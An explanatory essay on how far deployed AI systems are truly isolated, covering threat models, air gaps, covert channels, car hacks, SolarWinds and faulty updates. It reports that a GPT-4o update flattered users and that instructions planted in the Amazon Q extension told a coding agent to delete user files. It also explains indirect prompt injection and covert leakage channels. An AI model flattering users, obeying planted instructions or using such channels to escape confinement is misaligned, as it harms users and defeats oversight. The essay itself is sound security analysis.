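# How isolated are deployed AI systems? Updates, connectivity and tool access

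## What does it mean to say that an AI system is isolated?

A computer system is isolated when nothing can pass between it and the outside world, or when things can pass only along paths its operators have listed. Engineers have long made isolation claims about stock exchanges, power plants and the electronics inside cars, and people now make them about AI. Hospitals say that patient data never leaves the server their model runs on. Laboratories say that a model under test cannot reach the internet, and some proposals for handling very capable AI depend on keeping it isolated. In each case someone looks at how a machine is connected and concludes that a certain harm cannot happen. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how accurately the connections were described and on which of several meanings of "isolated" the speaker intended.

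### A model on a hospital computer

In March 2025, University Medicine Magdeburg, in Germany, gave its employees a language model that answers their questions and runs on the hospital's own hardware. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses a freely available model from Meta and had 322 registered users about two months after it opened. The hospital chose this setup for data security. Many cloud chatbots train on what their users type, which a hospital cannot accept for patient records, and Magdeburg was willing to pay roughly ten times the price of a public cloud service to avoid it. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, a 2026 review, gives the same reason for hospitals in general and mentions Japanese hospitals that already run models on internal servers.

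Whether such a computer is isolated depends on whom the hospital is worried about. Security engineers write this down as a threat model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) defines a threat model as a description of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, what they can do and what they want. Isolation is easy to achieve if the threat model contains only strangers on the internet, but much harder if it also includes a curious employee or the firm that services the server. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes outside attacks from inside attacks, in which somebody with legitimate access uses it in ways that whoever granted it did not approve. The US medical regulator, the FDA, goes further in its February 2026 guidance for device makers, which recommends that they treat hospital networks as hostile and assume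 an adversary who can alter, drop and replay the traffic. A staff chatbot is not normally a medical device, so the guidance would not cover it, but the chatbot would be on the same network.

A channel is any path by which data, instructions or changes can enter or leave a system. The hospital computer's obvious channels include the network cable, the keyboard and screen, the USB ports and the technician's laptop. People tend to forget others, such as the backups, the monitoring software that reports when the server runs hot, and the doctor who copies an answer into an email.

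The most drastic way for the hospital to restrict these channels is an air gap, which physically separates a computer or network from all outside networks. In Shirey's definition, the two sides have no physical connection, and data crosses only by hand, under human control. Malware can still cross this way, as Stuxnet did on a portable drive. The definition doesn't mention wireless connections. In 2022, a working group on the rules for website certificates considered adding the words "or wirelessly", in an exchange quoted in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022). Some people use the term more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* page includes "logical" air gaps, where encryption and access rules separate two systems on the same network, so a hospital manager and a software vendor could both say "air-gapped" and mean different things.

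A sandbox restricts the program but leaves the computer connected. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a controlled environment that keeps software away from every resource except those it has authorization to use. Engineers often build a sandbox from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and runs on a shared physical computer. Containment is the general term for limits of this kind, which are enforced from outside the model.

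Egress is traffic leaving for other networks. The hospital might block all of it, or permit only the destinations on an allowlist. NIST's 2025 definition of an allowlist, which a guide from CodePath quotes, is "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision". An older definition, in NIST's entry for *whitelist* (the former name), describes the things on the list as "known to be benign". The newer definition is better because a permitted destination is not necessarily harmless.

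### The form of the argument

An isolation argument, written out, looks like this:

1. The harm can happen only if something passes between the system and the outside.
2. These are all the channels along which anything could pass.
3. Each of them is closed.
4. Therefore the harm cannot happen.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false for some harms. A nurse who reads a wrong dose off the screen can hurt a patient with no outsider involved, and isolation cannot prevent that. An inspector can check the third premise one channel at a time. The second premise, that the list of channels is complete, is harder to check because testing the listed channels doesn't show whether any are missing.

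Security engineers map the ways an attacker could cause an incident as an attack tree, with the incident at the root and the ways of causing it branching out below. Shirey explains that an attacker needs any one of the branches at an OR-node and all of them at an AND-node. A list of channels is an OR-node, so the defender has to close every one. But some harms require two things at once. An outsider who wants to plant an instruction in the hospital's model and receive patient records in return needs both a way in and a way out, so closing either would stop that particular theft.

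### Three claims under one word

People who call a system isolated may be making any of three claims.

An AI system can be isolated in three ways. Nobody outside can reach it, nothing inside it can get out, or it stays as it was when somebody assessed it.

A system can be closed to network traffic in one direction and open in the other. Some secure networks use one-way hardware that lets data in but physically cannot carry any out, so a machine behind it cannot send data out, at least over the network. Many ordinary office firewalls do roughly the reverse. They block unsolicited connections from outside but let programs inside contact almost anything.

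Evidence that outsiders cannot access a system can be mistaken for evidence that data cannot leave it. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Structured Lymphoma Progression Reports from Cross-sectional Imaging* describes two models on a dedicated server behind a hospital's firewall, with logins for authorized staff and encrypted connections, "preventing any data from leaving the secure environment". The logins control who can query the models, and the encryption stops eavesdroppers on the hospital network, but neither prevents an authorized user, or the server itself, from sending data elsewhere. The firewall might, depending on its rules. This level of care is ordinary for a study about radiology reports and may well satisfy the hospital's privacy office, but it would not be enough if the threat model included an insider.

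A claim that an AI system will not change can prove false even if nobody attacks the system. Grünig and colleagues remark that a different model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would run about twice as fast on the Magdeburg server and halve the cost. If the hospital switched to it, no outsider would have gained access and no records would have leaked, but every test of the old model would describe a system no longer in use. US law makes it hard to promise that a medical device that can connect to the internet will stay the same because, as the FDA explains, manufacturers must make updates and patches available on a regular cycle.

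### The confinement problem

The difficulty with the list of channels has been known for more than fifty years. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. Ordinary access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program has to see the data it works on, so the customer needs another way to be sure that it won't pass that data to its owner. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the program is doing its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

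Lampson then listed ways the data might escape. The program could store it until the owner returned, write it to a file the owner can read, or send a message. The owner needs a copy of the bill, and the amount billed can encode a little information. The program can also vary its load on the machine, which another program running there can detect as a change in speed. Lampson sorted these methods into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which he described as "not intended for information transfer at all". A covert channel is typically a side effect of software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out, so a search for faults may well miss it.

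Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose the supplier of the chat software receives a monthly count of queries for licensing. If the program can influence that count and an outsider can read it, the count is a very narrow channel through which patient data could leave, even though nobody at the hospital thinks of it that way.

Lampson considered total isolation, in which a program may not call any other program. He judged this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His weaker rule allows a program to call others if each of them is either trusted or also confined. Anyone vouching for a model must therefore vouch for whatever the model calls, and for whatever those programs call in turn. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses, which is a strict version of no change.

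The next step is to list the remaining channels and block every one. Lampson argued that this could be done and described how. He also conceded that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his examples as a sufficient list for his argument. Two years later Steven Lipner replied that closing the covert channels would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to a summary of his paper in lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson had offered a less demanding fallback, limiting how much a covert channel can carry. But Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting the amount does not necessarily limit the harm when the sender can choose which fact to leak.

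### How the list carries the argument

Regulators today have the same trouble with lists. The FDA counts a medical device as able to connect to the internet if it has network or cloud connections, radio links such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, the magnetic signalling that some implants use, or physical sockets such as USB or serial ports. A device qualifies even if its maker never meant it to go online, and even if its only connection is a USB cable that a technician plugs in briefly for servicing. The FDA calls this list "illustrative, not exhaustive". An open-ended list suits a regulator that wants broad coverage, but it can't support an argument that a system is isolated, because the second premise of that argument is that the list is exhaustive.

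Even with a complete list of channels, an inspector can be less sure that all of them are closed as the list gets longer. Suppose the inspector has examined *n* channels, and each is closed with probability *p*. If failures are independent, the probability that all of them are closed is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.99, this is 0.82 for 20 channels, 0.61 for 50, and slightly under 0.5 for 69. To be 95 percent sure that all 50 are closed, the inspector would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of each.

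The 0.99 is made up. The FDA's view is that nobody can estimate the probability of a cybersecurity incident from past data or modelling, and there's no reason to think a hospital could do better for its own server. The calculation is useful for little besides showing how fast confidence falls as the list grows.

It is also doubtful that the channels fail independently. Many channels in the hospital probably depend on the same firewall, the same administrator's password, or the same technician's mistaken idea of the default settings. Failures with a shared cause happen together, which raises the chance that every channel is closed at once. In the table, each channel stays at 0.99 and only the relationship between failures varies.

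| How failures relate | All 20 closed | All 50 closed |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Independent | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Half of each channel's risk comes from one shared cause | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| All of it comes from one shared cause | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Closing one channel can also open another. If the hospital blocks updates over the network, for example, staff may start carrying them in on USB sticks. This lowers the chance that every channel is closed toward the figure in the top row, which for 20 channels is not far below the figure for independent channels. Shared causes seem more common than this kind of substitution, so *pⁿ* probably underestimates the chance that all the listed channels are closed. But when a shared cause does fail, many channels open together.

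None of this accounts for channels that the inspector never thought of. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that no open channel is missing from the list, independent of the results for the listed channels. The chance that the system is isolated then falls from 0.82 to 0.74, and even perfect work on all 20 listed channels could not raise it above 0.9.

### Four additions to the list

Rescorla describes how AI deployments grow more complex. In the simplest, a user types and a model answers. The next step is retrieval, which fetches documents, web pages or messages and adds them to the model's input. The step after that is tool access, which lets the model run code, call services or act through a user's accounts. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools to complete a task. Each step lets more people influence what the system does, starting with the people who wrote the retrieved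 documents.

The Magdeburg system was fairly simple at first. In a survey by Grünig and colleagues, some users wanted to supply their own PDF files, and others suggested a mobile version or a connection to the hospital's main information system. The team also planned to offer retrieval and agent services soon. Each of these reasonable additions would add to the list of channels.

Four such additions matter most, and they bear on the three claims differently.

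If isolation means that a system does not change, updates end it most directly. An over-the-air update, which a maker sends remotely to a device already in use, replaces the software that was assessed. Attackers can also use the connection that delivers the update to get into the device.

Cloud services weaken all three claims. Questions and data go to the provider, and the provider can replace the model without the customer doing anything. The provider's staff and suppliers can also get into the system, as can anyone who carries out a supply-chain compromise (an attack on victims through a supplier's software, service or credentials).

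Retrieved text casts doubt on the claim that outsiders have no way in. Someone who writes a web page never logs in to the hospital's model, but their words become part of its input when the page is retrieved. Those words may include an indirect prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that the model may follow as if its user had given them.

Tools mainly weaken the claim that a system has no way out, because a model that can send email or call an outside service is designed to send data out. They can also weaken the other two claims, when a tool brings in outside text or can change the system's own files. How much harm follows then depends on the system's authority, meaning what it is permitted to do with the things it can reach.

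## What became of the claim that factories and cars were isolated?

People considered the machinery in factories, power plants and cars isolated long before anyone wanted to isolate an AI model, and for years they were right. A plant's control computers ran on their own wiring, and a car's electronics exchanged signals only with each other. Then owners and manufacturers added connections, usually for sensible reasons, and many of them kept believing the machinery was isolated. Inspectors, security companies and university researchers have since checked many of these beliefs and published their findings.

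### Eleven connections on average

An industrial control system is the network of computers that opens a plant's valves, runs its motors and trips its circuit breakers. Sean McGurk, who directed the cybersecurity operations center at the US Department of Homeland Security, testified in May 2011 that the department had never found this network separated from a company's office network, where people read email and browse the web. The usual claim is that the two are separate. His testimony, published in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011), drew on hundreds of assessments at private companies. He said the department found 11 direct connections between the networks on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

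McGurk put it more strongly after leaving the government. He told FedScoop that he had conducted over 500 assessments around the world, and that each time somebody had assured him there was no connection and had been wrong. If so, these companies didn't know they had a connection, so they had not weighed the risk and accepted it.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. McGurk gave no breakdown of them, and the assessments were voluntary, so they covered companies that had asked for help, some because an intruder was already inside. The figure of 11 is a mean, which a few plants with hundreds of links would pull above the typical value. A link to the office network also doesn't expose a plant directly to the internet, since an outsider would have to get into the office network first. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggested at the same hearing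 that this was not much of an obstacle. Senior intelligence officials had told him they had never seen an unclassified system that hadn't been penetrated. Still, the sample would have to be very skewed for hundreds of assessments to find no separated network at all.

Separation mattered so much in these plants because the equipment had few other defenses. McGurk explained that much of it was 10, 20 or 30 years old and that operators could not simply add modern security software, so they had to enclose it in a protected network or reduce the risk some other way. An attack could also do physical damage. In a 2007 experiment called Aurora, the department showed that tampering with digital protective circuits could destroy large rotating machines that take years to repair or replace.

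### Networks with a real gap

Some networks were physically disconnected from the outside, including the one at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, crossed that air gap on a portable drive. It drove centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran took about a thousand centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, and the plant's staff do not seem to have worked out why they were failing. A small antivirus company in Belarus found the malware on a customer's computer in June 2010, after it had spread well beyond Natanz. Dean Turner of the security company Symantec told the 2011 hearing that Stuxnet was the first publicly known threat aimed at industrial control systems.

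Natanz had no connection to the internet, as claimed. But a plant's controllers need software, and if it can't arrive over a network, someone has to carry it in.

The US military kept its classified networks apart from the public internet, but in 2008 somebody plugged an infected USB drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread through both classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, made the episode public in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The Pentagon responded to the infection by banning USB drives for more than a year. Some analysts attribute the malware, now known as Agent.BTZ, to Turla, an espionage group that several governments have linked to Russia, though according to ESET (2021) other experts are not convinced.

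ESET, a Slovak security company, set out to review every known family of malware built for air-gapped networks. It combined the published findings of more than ten organizations with some analysis of its own and counted 17 families over about 15 years. Three are known only from leaked documents. All 17 were built for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. They all attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap.

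ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using anything more exotic than a USB drive. Academic researchers regularly demonstrate ways to send data out of an isolated computer through physical side effects of its operation, much like the covert channels that worried Lampson in 1973. Those demonstrations attract a lot of attention, but ESET advised dealing with USB drives first.

One limitation of the count is that ESET can only include malware that somebody has found. Security companies find most new malware through reports their products send from customers' machines, and air-gapped machines send none. Several of the 17 families ran for years before anyone exposed them. An attacker using an exotic method would presumably be even harder to catch, so the absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

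The second comes from ESET's definition, which covers only malware that communicates with an isolated system offline. If an intruder got into a supposedly air-gapped plant through one of McGurk's 11 forgotten connections, ESET would not count the malware, because there was no air gap to cross. The two sets of figures therefore describe different failures. McGurk's inspectors found channels missing from the owners' lists, whereas the owners in ESET's cases surely knew that people carried drives in and out but mistakenly treated that channel as closed.

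More cases have come to light since 2021. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* summarizes a later ESET investigation of GoldenJackal, a group that also used USB drives to steal information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

### What the gaps were worth

The same evidence suggests that air gaps still kept most attackers out. ESET attributes all 17 families to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled, patient and well funded, and none to ordinary criminals. It described its subject as 15 years of effort by nation states. By contrast, Turner told Congress that anyone could buy a popular kit for attacking connected computers for about $400 and use it with little or no technical knowledge. Phillip Bond, who led an industry association, testified that the security company McAfee had identified more than 20 million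 new pieces of malware in 2010.

The difference between ESET's 17 and McAfee's 20 million is so large that it would probably remain after any reasonable correction, though the comparison is not a fair one. ESET counted malware families while McAfee counted individual samples, there are far fewer air-gapped computers to attack, and some of the malware on them has surely gone unnoticed.

The air gap also limited the attackers who did cross it. About half of the malware families could only carry information out. Their operators could not send new commands or fix mistakes, so they had to decide in advance what the malware would do. Families that allowed communication in both directions mostly supported a few simple commands, and each exchange had to wait for someone to carry a drive across, usually an employee who did not know what was on it. In rarer cases, nothing on the attacker's side was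 online, and ESET concluded that the attacker must have had an operator or collaborator on site.

The ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas said that an air gap is "not a silver bullet" but that a fully air-gapped system enjoys extra protection. If the hospital in Magdeburg air-gapped its language model, it could probably stop worrying about the criminal with the $400 kit. It would still have to worry about whatever its own technicians carry in and, if it has any reason to, about foreign intelligence services.

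### The objection about physical access

With cars, the question of isolation turned into a public argument, and each side's position can be followed from one study to the next.

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, which share internal networks so that, for example, the radio can get louder as the car speeds up. In 2010 Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They attached their own equipment to the internal networks of a complete car and could control nearly everything that had a computer in it. That included everything from the brakes to the windshield wipers, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020). The team could engage or release individual brakes no matter what the driver did. There was little protection within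 each network, so a component could in effect reach every other component on the same network.

Critics accepted the finding that the car's internal network had no defenses but questioned whether it needed any. An attacker first had to get inside the car and plug something in, and anyone who could do that could do as much harm by cutting the brake lines. This is a good argument, and Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, from the same team, called it justifiable in their 2011 reply, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*.

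But the argument works only if an attacker has to plug something in to reach the network. The team tested this by surveying every way digital signals could get into a mass-produced sedan without the attacker touching it. They grouped the channels into short-range radio, long-range radio and those that work through an intermediary, such as a mechanic or a music disc. Then they examined one or two in each group closely.

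| Channel | Why the car had it | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Garage diagnostic equipment | Servicing, updating the car's computers | Full control, and the equipment could infect further cars |
| CD player | Music | Full control |
| Bluetooth | Hands-free phone calls | Full control |
| Built-in cellular unit | Crash alerts, navigation, remote diagnostics | Full control from any distance |
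| Tire-pressure sensors | Warnings required by US law | A way to trigger code already in the car |
| FM radio data | Information about the station | A way to trigger code already in the car |
| GPS | Navigation | No practical way in, in the team's judgment |

"Full control" means control of everything the car's computers controlled, which in this model did not include the steering. In one test, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart responded to a single command sent over the cellular network. For safety, the command only made them chime.

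The brake-line comparison fails here because cutting brake lines requires visiting each car, whereas an attacker using the cellular unit could be anywhere and could reach many cars at once. The objection was fair while cars were unconnected. Checkoway and colleagues explained that manufacturers had not traditionally needed to anticipate an outside attacker, since anyone close enough to modify a car's systems was close enough to damage it physically. By 2011, a stranger could contact millions of cars by phone or over the internet.

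The study tested two equivalent cars of one model to rule out a fluke, and the team couldn't say how far the results applied to other models. They also knew of no real attacks and called the more frightening scenarios highly speculative. But one ordinary sedan was enough to refute the general objection that attackers must have physical access.

Most cars have several internal networks. Even the specialists on the team guessed in 2010 that engineers had separated them for security, with the critical components on one and the radio and similar parts on another. According to a footnote, people in the industry later told them that the separation often had more to do with bandwidth and fitting the parts together. A few components also sat on more than one network and acted as bridges, so anyone who took over the CD player could get from there to the brakes.

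### Five years to fix an Impala

The car was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, made by General Motors, though the team did not name it in 2011. They had reported the problem privately to GM and to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in spring 2010. WIRED reported in September 2015 that GM had taken almost five years to protect its customers fully. Checkoway estimated that several million vulnerable vehicles were on the road during that time.

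GM first tried to restore the isolation from outside the car. In 2011 it had its mobile carrier, Verizon, block the cars' cellular units from opening data connections to any server except GM's own. This allowlist was a reasonable measure, but on roughly one restart in 10 or 12, the Impala registered with the network in a way that made the block ineffective. The researchers never fully understood why. They told GM, which adjusted the block, and they went on to demonstrate the attack for a television documentary in 2012 and again for *60 Minutes* in late 2014.

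The problem went away only when GM replaced the software in the cars, between November 2014 and the first months of 2015. It did this over the air, through the same cellular connection the researchers had used to get in. This surprised the researchers, who had believed that the units could be updated only at a dealership. Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, told WIRED that the company had found a way to update a system "not necessarily designed to do so". The researchers had spent years listing the ways into this car but had missed this one, and GM itself seems to have discovered it late.

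### The Jeep

Four years after the 2011 study, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) still described the physical-access objection as the widespread criticism of this kind of research. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had earlier worked on cars they could plug into. This time they controlled parts of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network, and a WIRED journalist was driving it during the public demonstration in July 2015.

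Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, wrote that he could have compromised any one of 1.4 million vehicles across the United States from his living room, as long as the vehicle was switched on. He and Valasek got in through the entertainment unit in the dashboard. Fiat Chrysler had intended some separation between this unit and the systems that drive the car, and had put a gateway between them, but the gateway accepted replacement software without verifying it. Miller thought that he and Valasek would probably have given up before they reached the brakes if the gateway had verified the software. He also recalled that they attacked the Jeep successfully hundreds of times and that it never reported a problem to its manufacturer.

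The manufacturer knew about the opening well before the demonstration. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, wrote in a chronology for the regulator that an outside firm's security test had found it in January 2014. A communications port had been "unintentionally left in an open condition", and the radio's firewall let in outside devices by default. The supplier began work on a fix immediately, and new cars came with the port closed from July 2014. Owners of cars already on the road waited another year for a fix.

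Then it all happened within about ten days:

- On July 14, 2015, a company committee approved free software updates for the affected cars, and two days later the company released the software.
- On July 20, Miller and Valasek's report reached NHTSA. WIRED's article appeared the next day, and NHTSA asked for a formal safety recall.
- On July 22 and 23, the mobile carrier tested a block on the open port and then applied it nationwide. Owners did not have to do anything.
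- On July 23, the company agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles, while maintaining that the weakness was not a "defect" in the legal sense.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on July 24, 2015, into whether the remedy worked and whether the supplier had sold similar units to other carmakers (*Software security vulnerability*, 2015). SC Media's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack* reported that the agency closed the inquiry the following January, after finding that the units in other companies' cars were not vulnerable. Neither the company nor NHTSA knew of any crash or injury, or of any attack outside research.

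The carrier's block took effect on every car at once, including some that nobody knew were at risk. In a second chronology, FCA US acknowledged that it had confirmed only on August 3 that some Jeep Renegades had the same weakness. The recall had missed them, but the carrier had already blocked access to the port on those cars too. The recall, which required an owner to plug in a USB drive or visit a dealer, was slower. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), the company had repaired 1,134,759 of 1,416,709 vehicles (80 percent) by the following July, leaving around 280,000 with the old software.

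The unrepaired cars now depended on a setting in another company's network for protection from long-range attack. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) identifies the network as Sprint's. GM's experience with Verizon shows how such a setting can fail, although there is no sign that this one did. Sprint's setting also did not stop short-range wireless attacks, which only the new software prevented.

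Miller told WIRED that he and Valasek staged a public demonstration because the academics' quieter approach with the Impala had not had the impact they wanted. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego half of the academic team, replied that publicity in 2010 might have helped attackers when GM was unable to respond, but that he might choose differently today. Publicity seems to have turned an optional update into a recall, but the two cases don't settle which approach works better, because the industry had five more years to prepare for the second.

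### Whose job was it to check?

The Impala is the clearest example of how these failures usually happen. An early design was isolated, so people reasonably left security out of it. Later somebody added a connection for crash alerts or hands-free calls, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the original reasoning still held.

Checkoway and colleagues offered an explanation for the last part. Carmakers bought software the way they bought mechanical parts, by writing a specification and paying a supplier to meet it. Often they never saw the source code. Each supplier tested its own part against the specification, and virtually all the weaknesses the team found lay where one company's code met another's. The Impala's CD player, for instance, could replace its own software from a disc. This feature was apparently left over from the supplier's earlier work, and the carmaker seems not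 to have known about it, so it could not have listed it as a channel.

The companies' own accounts support this. Massimilla said that GM's organization in 2010 "was not structured optimally" to deal with the problem. FCA US wrote that some weaknesses in its radios "were not identified at initial launch of connected services".

Fiat Chrysler and Natanz don't fit this pattern. Fiat Chrysler did have its radios tested, and the test found the open port, but the company lacked a quick way, or perhaps enough of a reason, to apply the result to cars it had already sold. At Natanz, nobody had added a convenient cable. McGurk's figures show that the owners of the plants his teams visited were wrong about their networks, but he did not document how they came to be wrong. Plausibly, most of the links were added later to systems that had once been separate, since such links typically let managers see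 production figures or let engineers work from their desks.

The car industry clearly pays much more attention to security than it did then. UC San Diego credits the 2010 study with new security standards, government programs and a much greater focus on security among the major carmakers, though the university was celebrating its own award and is not a neutral judge. Regulators have written rules for vehicle updates. Researchers, meanwhile, have gained access to cars and robots through the manufacturers' servers. After the Jeep hack, the CERT Coordination Center advised assuming that attackers would be skilled, possibly well funded and able to connect remotely. It recommended isolating safety-critical systems from connected ones or carefully limiting access to them. Four years later, Miller still could not find out how many carmakers had put a gateway between the entertainment unit and the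 steering, or how many of those gateways verified new software. The manufacturers had not published this, and he doubted that they had even told each other.

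## What do remote updates do to a safety assessment?

GM's remote repair of the Impala helped the owners, but it also showed that GM could replace the software in a car it had sold years earlier. Carmakers, phone companies and AI developers send updates remotely, often without asking the owner.

Remote updates can make a safety assessment unreliable in two ways. Whoever controls the update channel controls every system that accepts updates from it, so assessing a device is of little use unless the assessment also covers its maker. Each update also replaces the assessed system with a different one, which may contain an honest mistake even if the maker's security keeps intruders out.

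### From build to installation

Engineers write an update as source code, which other engineers can read. A build server turns the source code into the program that devices run, adding components from other companies. For an AI product, the package may also contain new model weights (the numbers the model has learned) or a new system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before every conversation). The maker signs the package and copies it to distribution servers. Devices fetch it, check the signature, install it and usually restart. Well-designed devices keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

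The maker keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into every device. To sign a package *m*, the maker computes its hash *H(m)*, a short string that in practice no other file will share, and uses the private key to create a signature from it. The device computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has altered even one character of the package on the way.

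A valid signature therefore proves that somebody holding the private key signed exactly this file. The Jeep's unverified gateway showed why that is useful. But the maker signs whatever the build produced, so the signature can't show that the file matches the source code that engineers reviewed, that anybody tested it, or that it is safe. It also can't show that the file is current. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so devices need another rule to stop anyone from reinstalling it.

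Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat verifying an AI model's origin as a separate task from checking its safety. They recommend checksums or signatures to verify origin. To check safety, they recommend searching the model for hidden malicious behavior and testing it in an isolated environment. They also describe mistakes in the build process of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, that would have let an attacker produce malicious releases. Users would have had little reason to doubt such a release because it would have come from the usual source.

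Software engineers have a partial remedy, the reproducible build. Several parties build the same source code independently and check that they get identical files, which would expose anything an intruder had added on one company's build server. This works less well for AI models, because retraining one is expensive and rarely produces the same weights.

### Signed by the right company

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their own networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added their own code. SolarWinds signed the altered program and offered it to customers as an ordinary update from late March 2020. Customers who checked the signature found it valid because SolarWinds had signed the file.

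The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The intruders went on to compromise only a small fraction of them. By February 2021, the White House had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in that group.

No one raised the alarm publicly for eight and a half months. FireEye, a security company that had installed the update itself, found the altered code in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools, before SolarWinds or the government had noticed it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off, and SolarWinds published a clean version within days. Removing the intruders took much longer because by then they had other ways into the networks they cared about.

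Orion servers normally sat behind their owners' firewalls, and an owner listing the ways in might well have left out the supplier. But the intruders also needed a connection out. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralized the malware, and that it had seen this happen on some networks. CISA added that some agencies could not practically run Orion that way.

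The altered Amazon Q extension is a smaller case, but the product was an AI agent. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs inside Visual Studio Code, a program for writing and editing code. Developers had installed the extension nearly a million times. In July 2025, according to Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2025), an outsider with an access token added malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The added code contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

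The instructions did nothing, because the code that should have delivered them contained a syntax error. Amazon's controls had failed at every earlier point.

The altered version came out on July 17. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated July 23, credited outside researchers with reporting the problem and announced that AWS had already released a replacement, so detection and replacement together took six days at most. The bulletin said that someone had "attempted" a code modification and that the issue had not affected end users. AWS acknowledged only in its fuller account that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. Both statements can be true, but a developer who read only the bulletin could easily have concluded that the altered version never shipped.

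The more authority an agent has, the less an attacker has to put in an update. The SolarWinds intruders had to write a malicious program, but whoever altered Amazon Q only had to write a request, because the assistant could already run commands on the developer's computer. Tools that a model calls over a network carry a similar risk, because their owners can change them after the user has approved them. In robots, the effects may also last. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised model updates among the attacks that can persistently distort the picture of the world a robot uses to plan.

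### When nobody attacks

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs with deep access to Windows. On July 19, 2024, it sent its customers' computers a small configuration file describing a kind of attack to look for. The file made the software read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Most of the computers crashed again when they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many were at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

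CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Computers that were offline during that time were unaffected. Those that had crashed usually couldn't stay running long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent were back online.

Microsoft had assessed and certified the CrowdStrike driver, the part of the software that runs deepest in Windows. But the configuration files, which could change what the driver did, arrived separately and did not go through that certification. Cautious customers had also set their computers to stay a version or two behind the latest release. That setting covered the program and not the configuration files, so their computers crashed too. A fault in CrowdStrike's own automatic checker had caused it to approve the faulty file.

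An AI model can fail without crashing, which makes the failure harder to spot. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users were complaining within a couple of days. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 as a stopgap, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

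OpenAI later said that the update had passed its usual tests and that users in a small trial had liked it, but that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns. It also disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name. A researcher who reported in that period that "GPT-4o" was safe in some respect could have tested any of several models.

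A remote update can change a system's behavior without changing the model. In July 2025 xAI altered the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot that answers people on the social network X, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI withdrew the change after 16 hours and said the underlying language model was not involved.

Grok changed again around the new year, when X let users edit any posted picture with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, extrapolating from a sample, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, and announced on January 14 that it had blocked edits putting real people in revealing clothing. An assessment of Grok's weights would not have covered the new button or the later restrictions.

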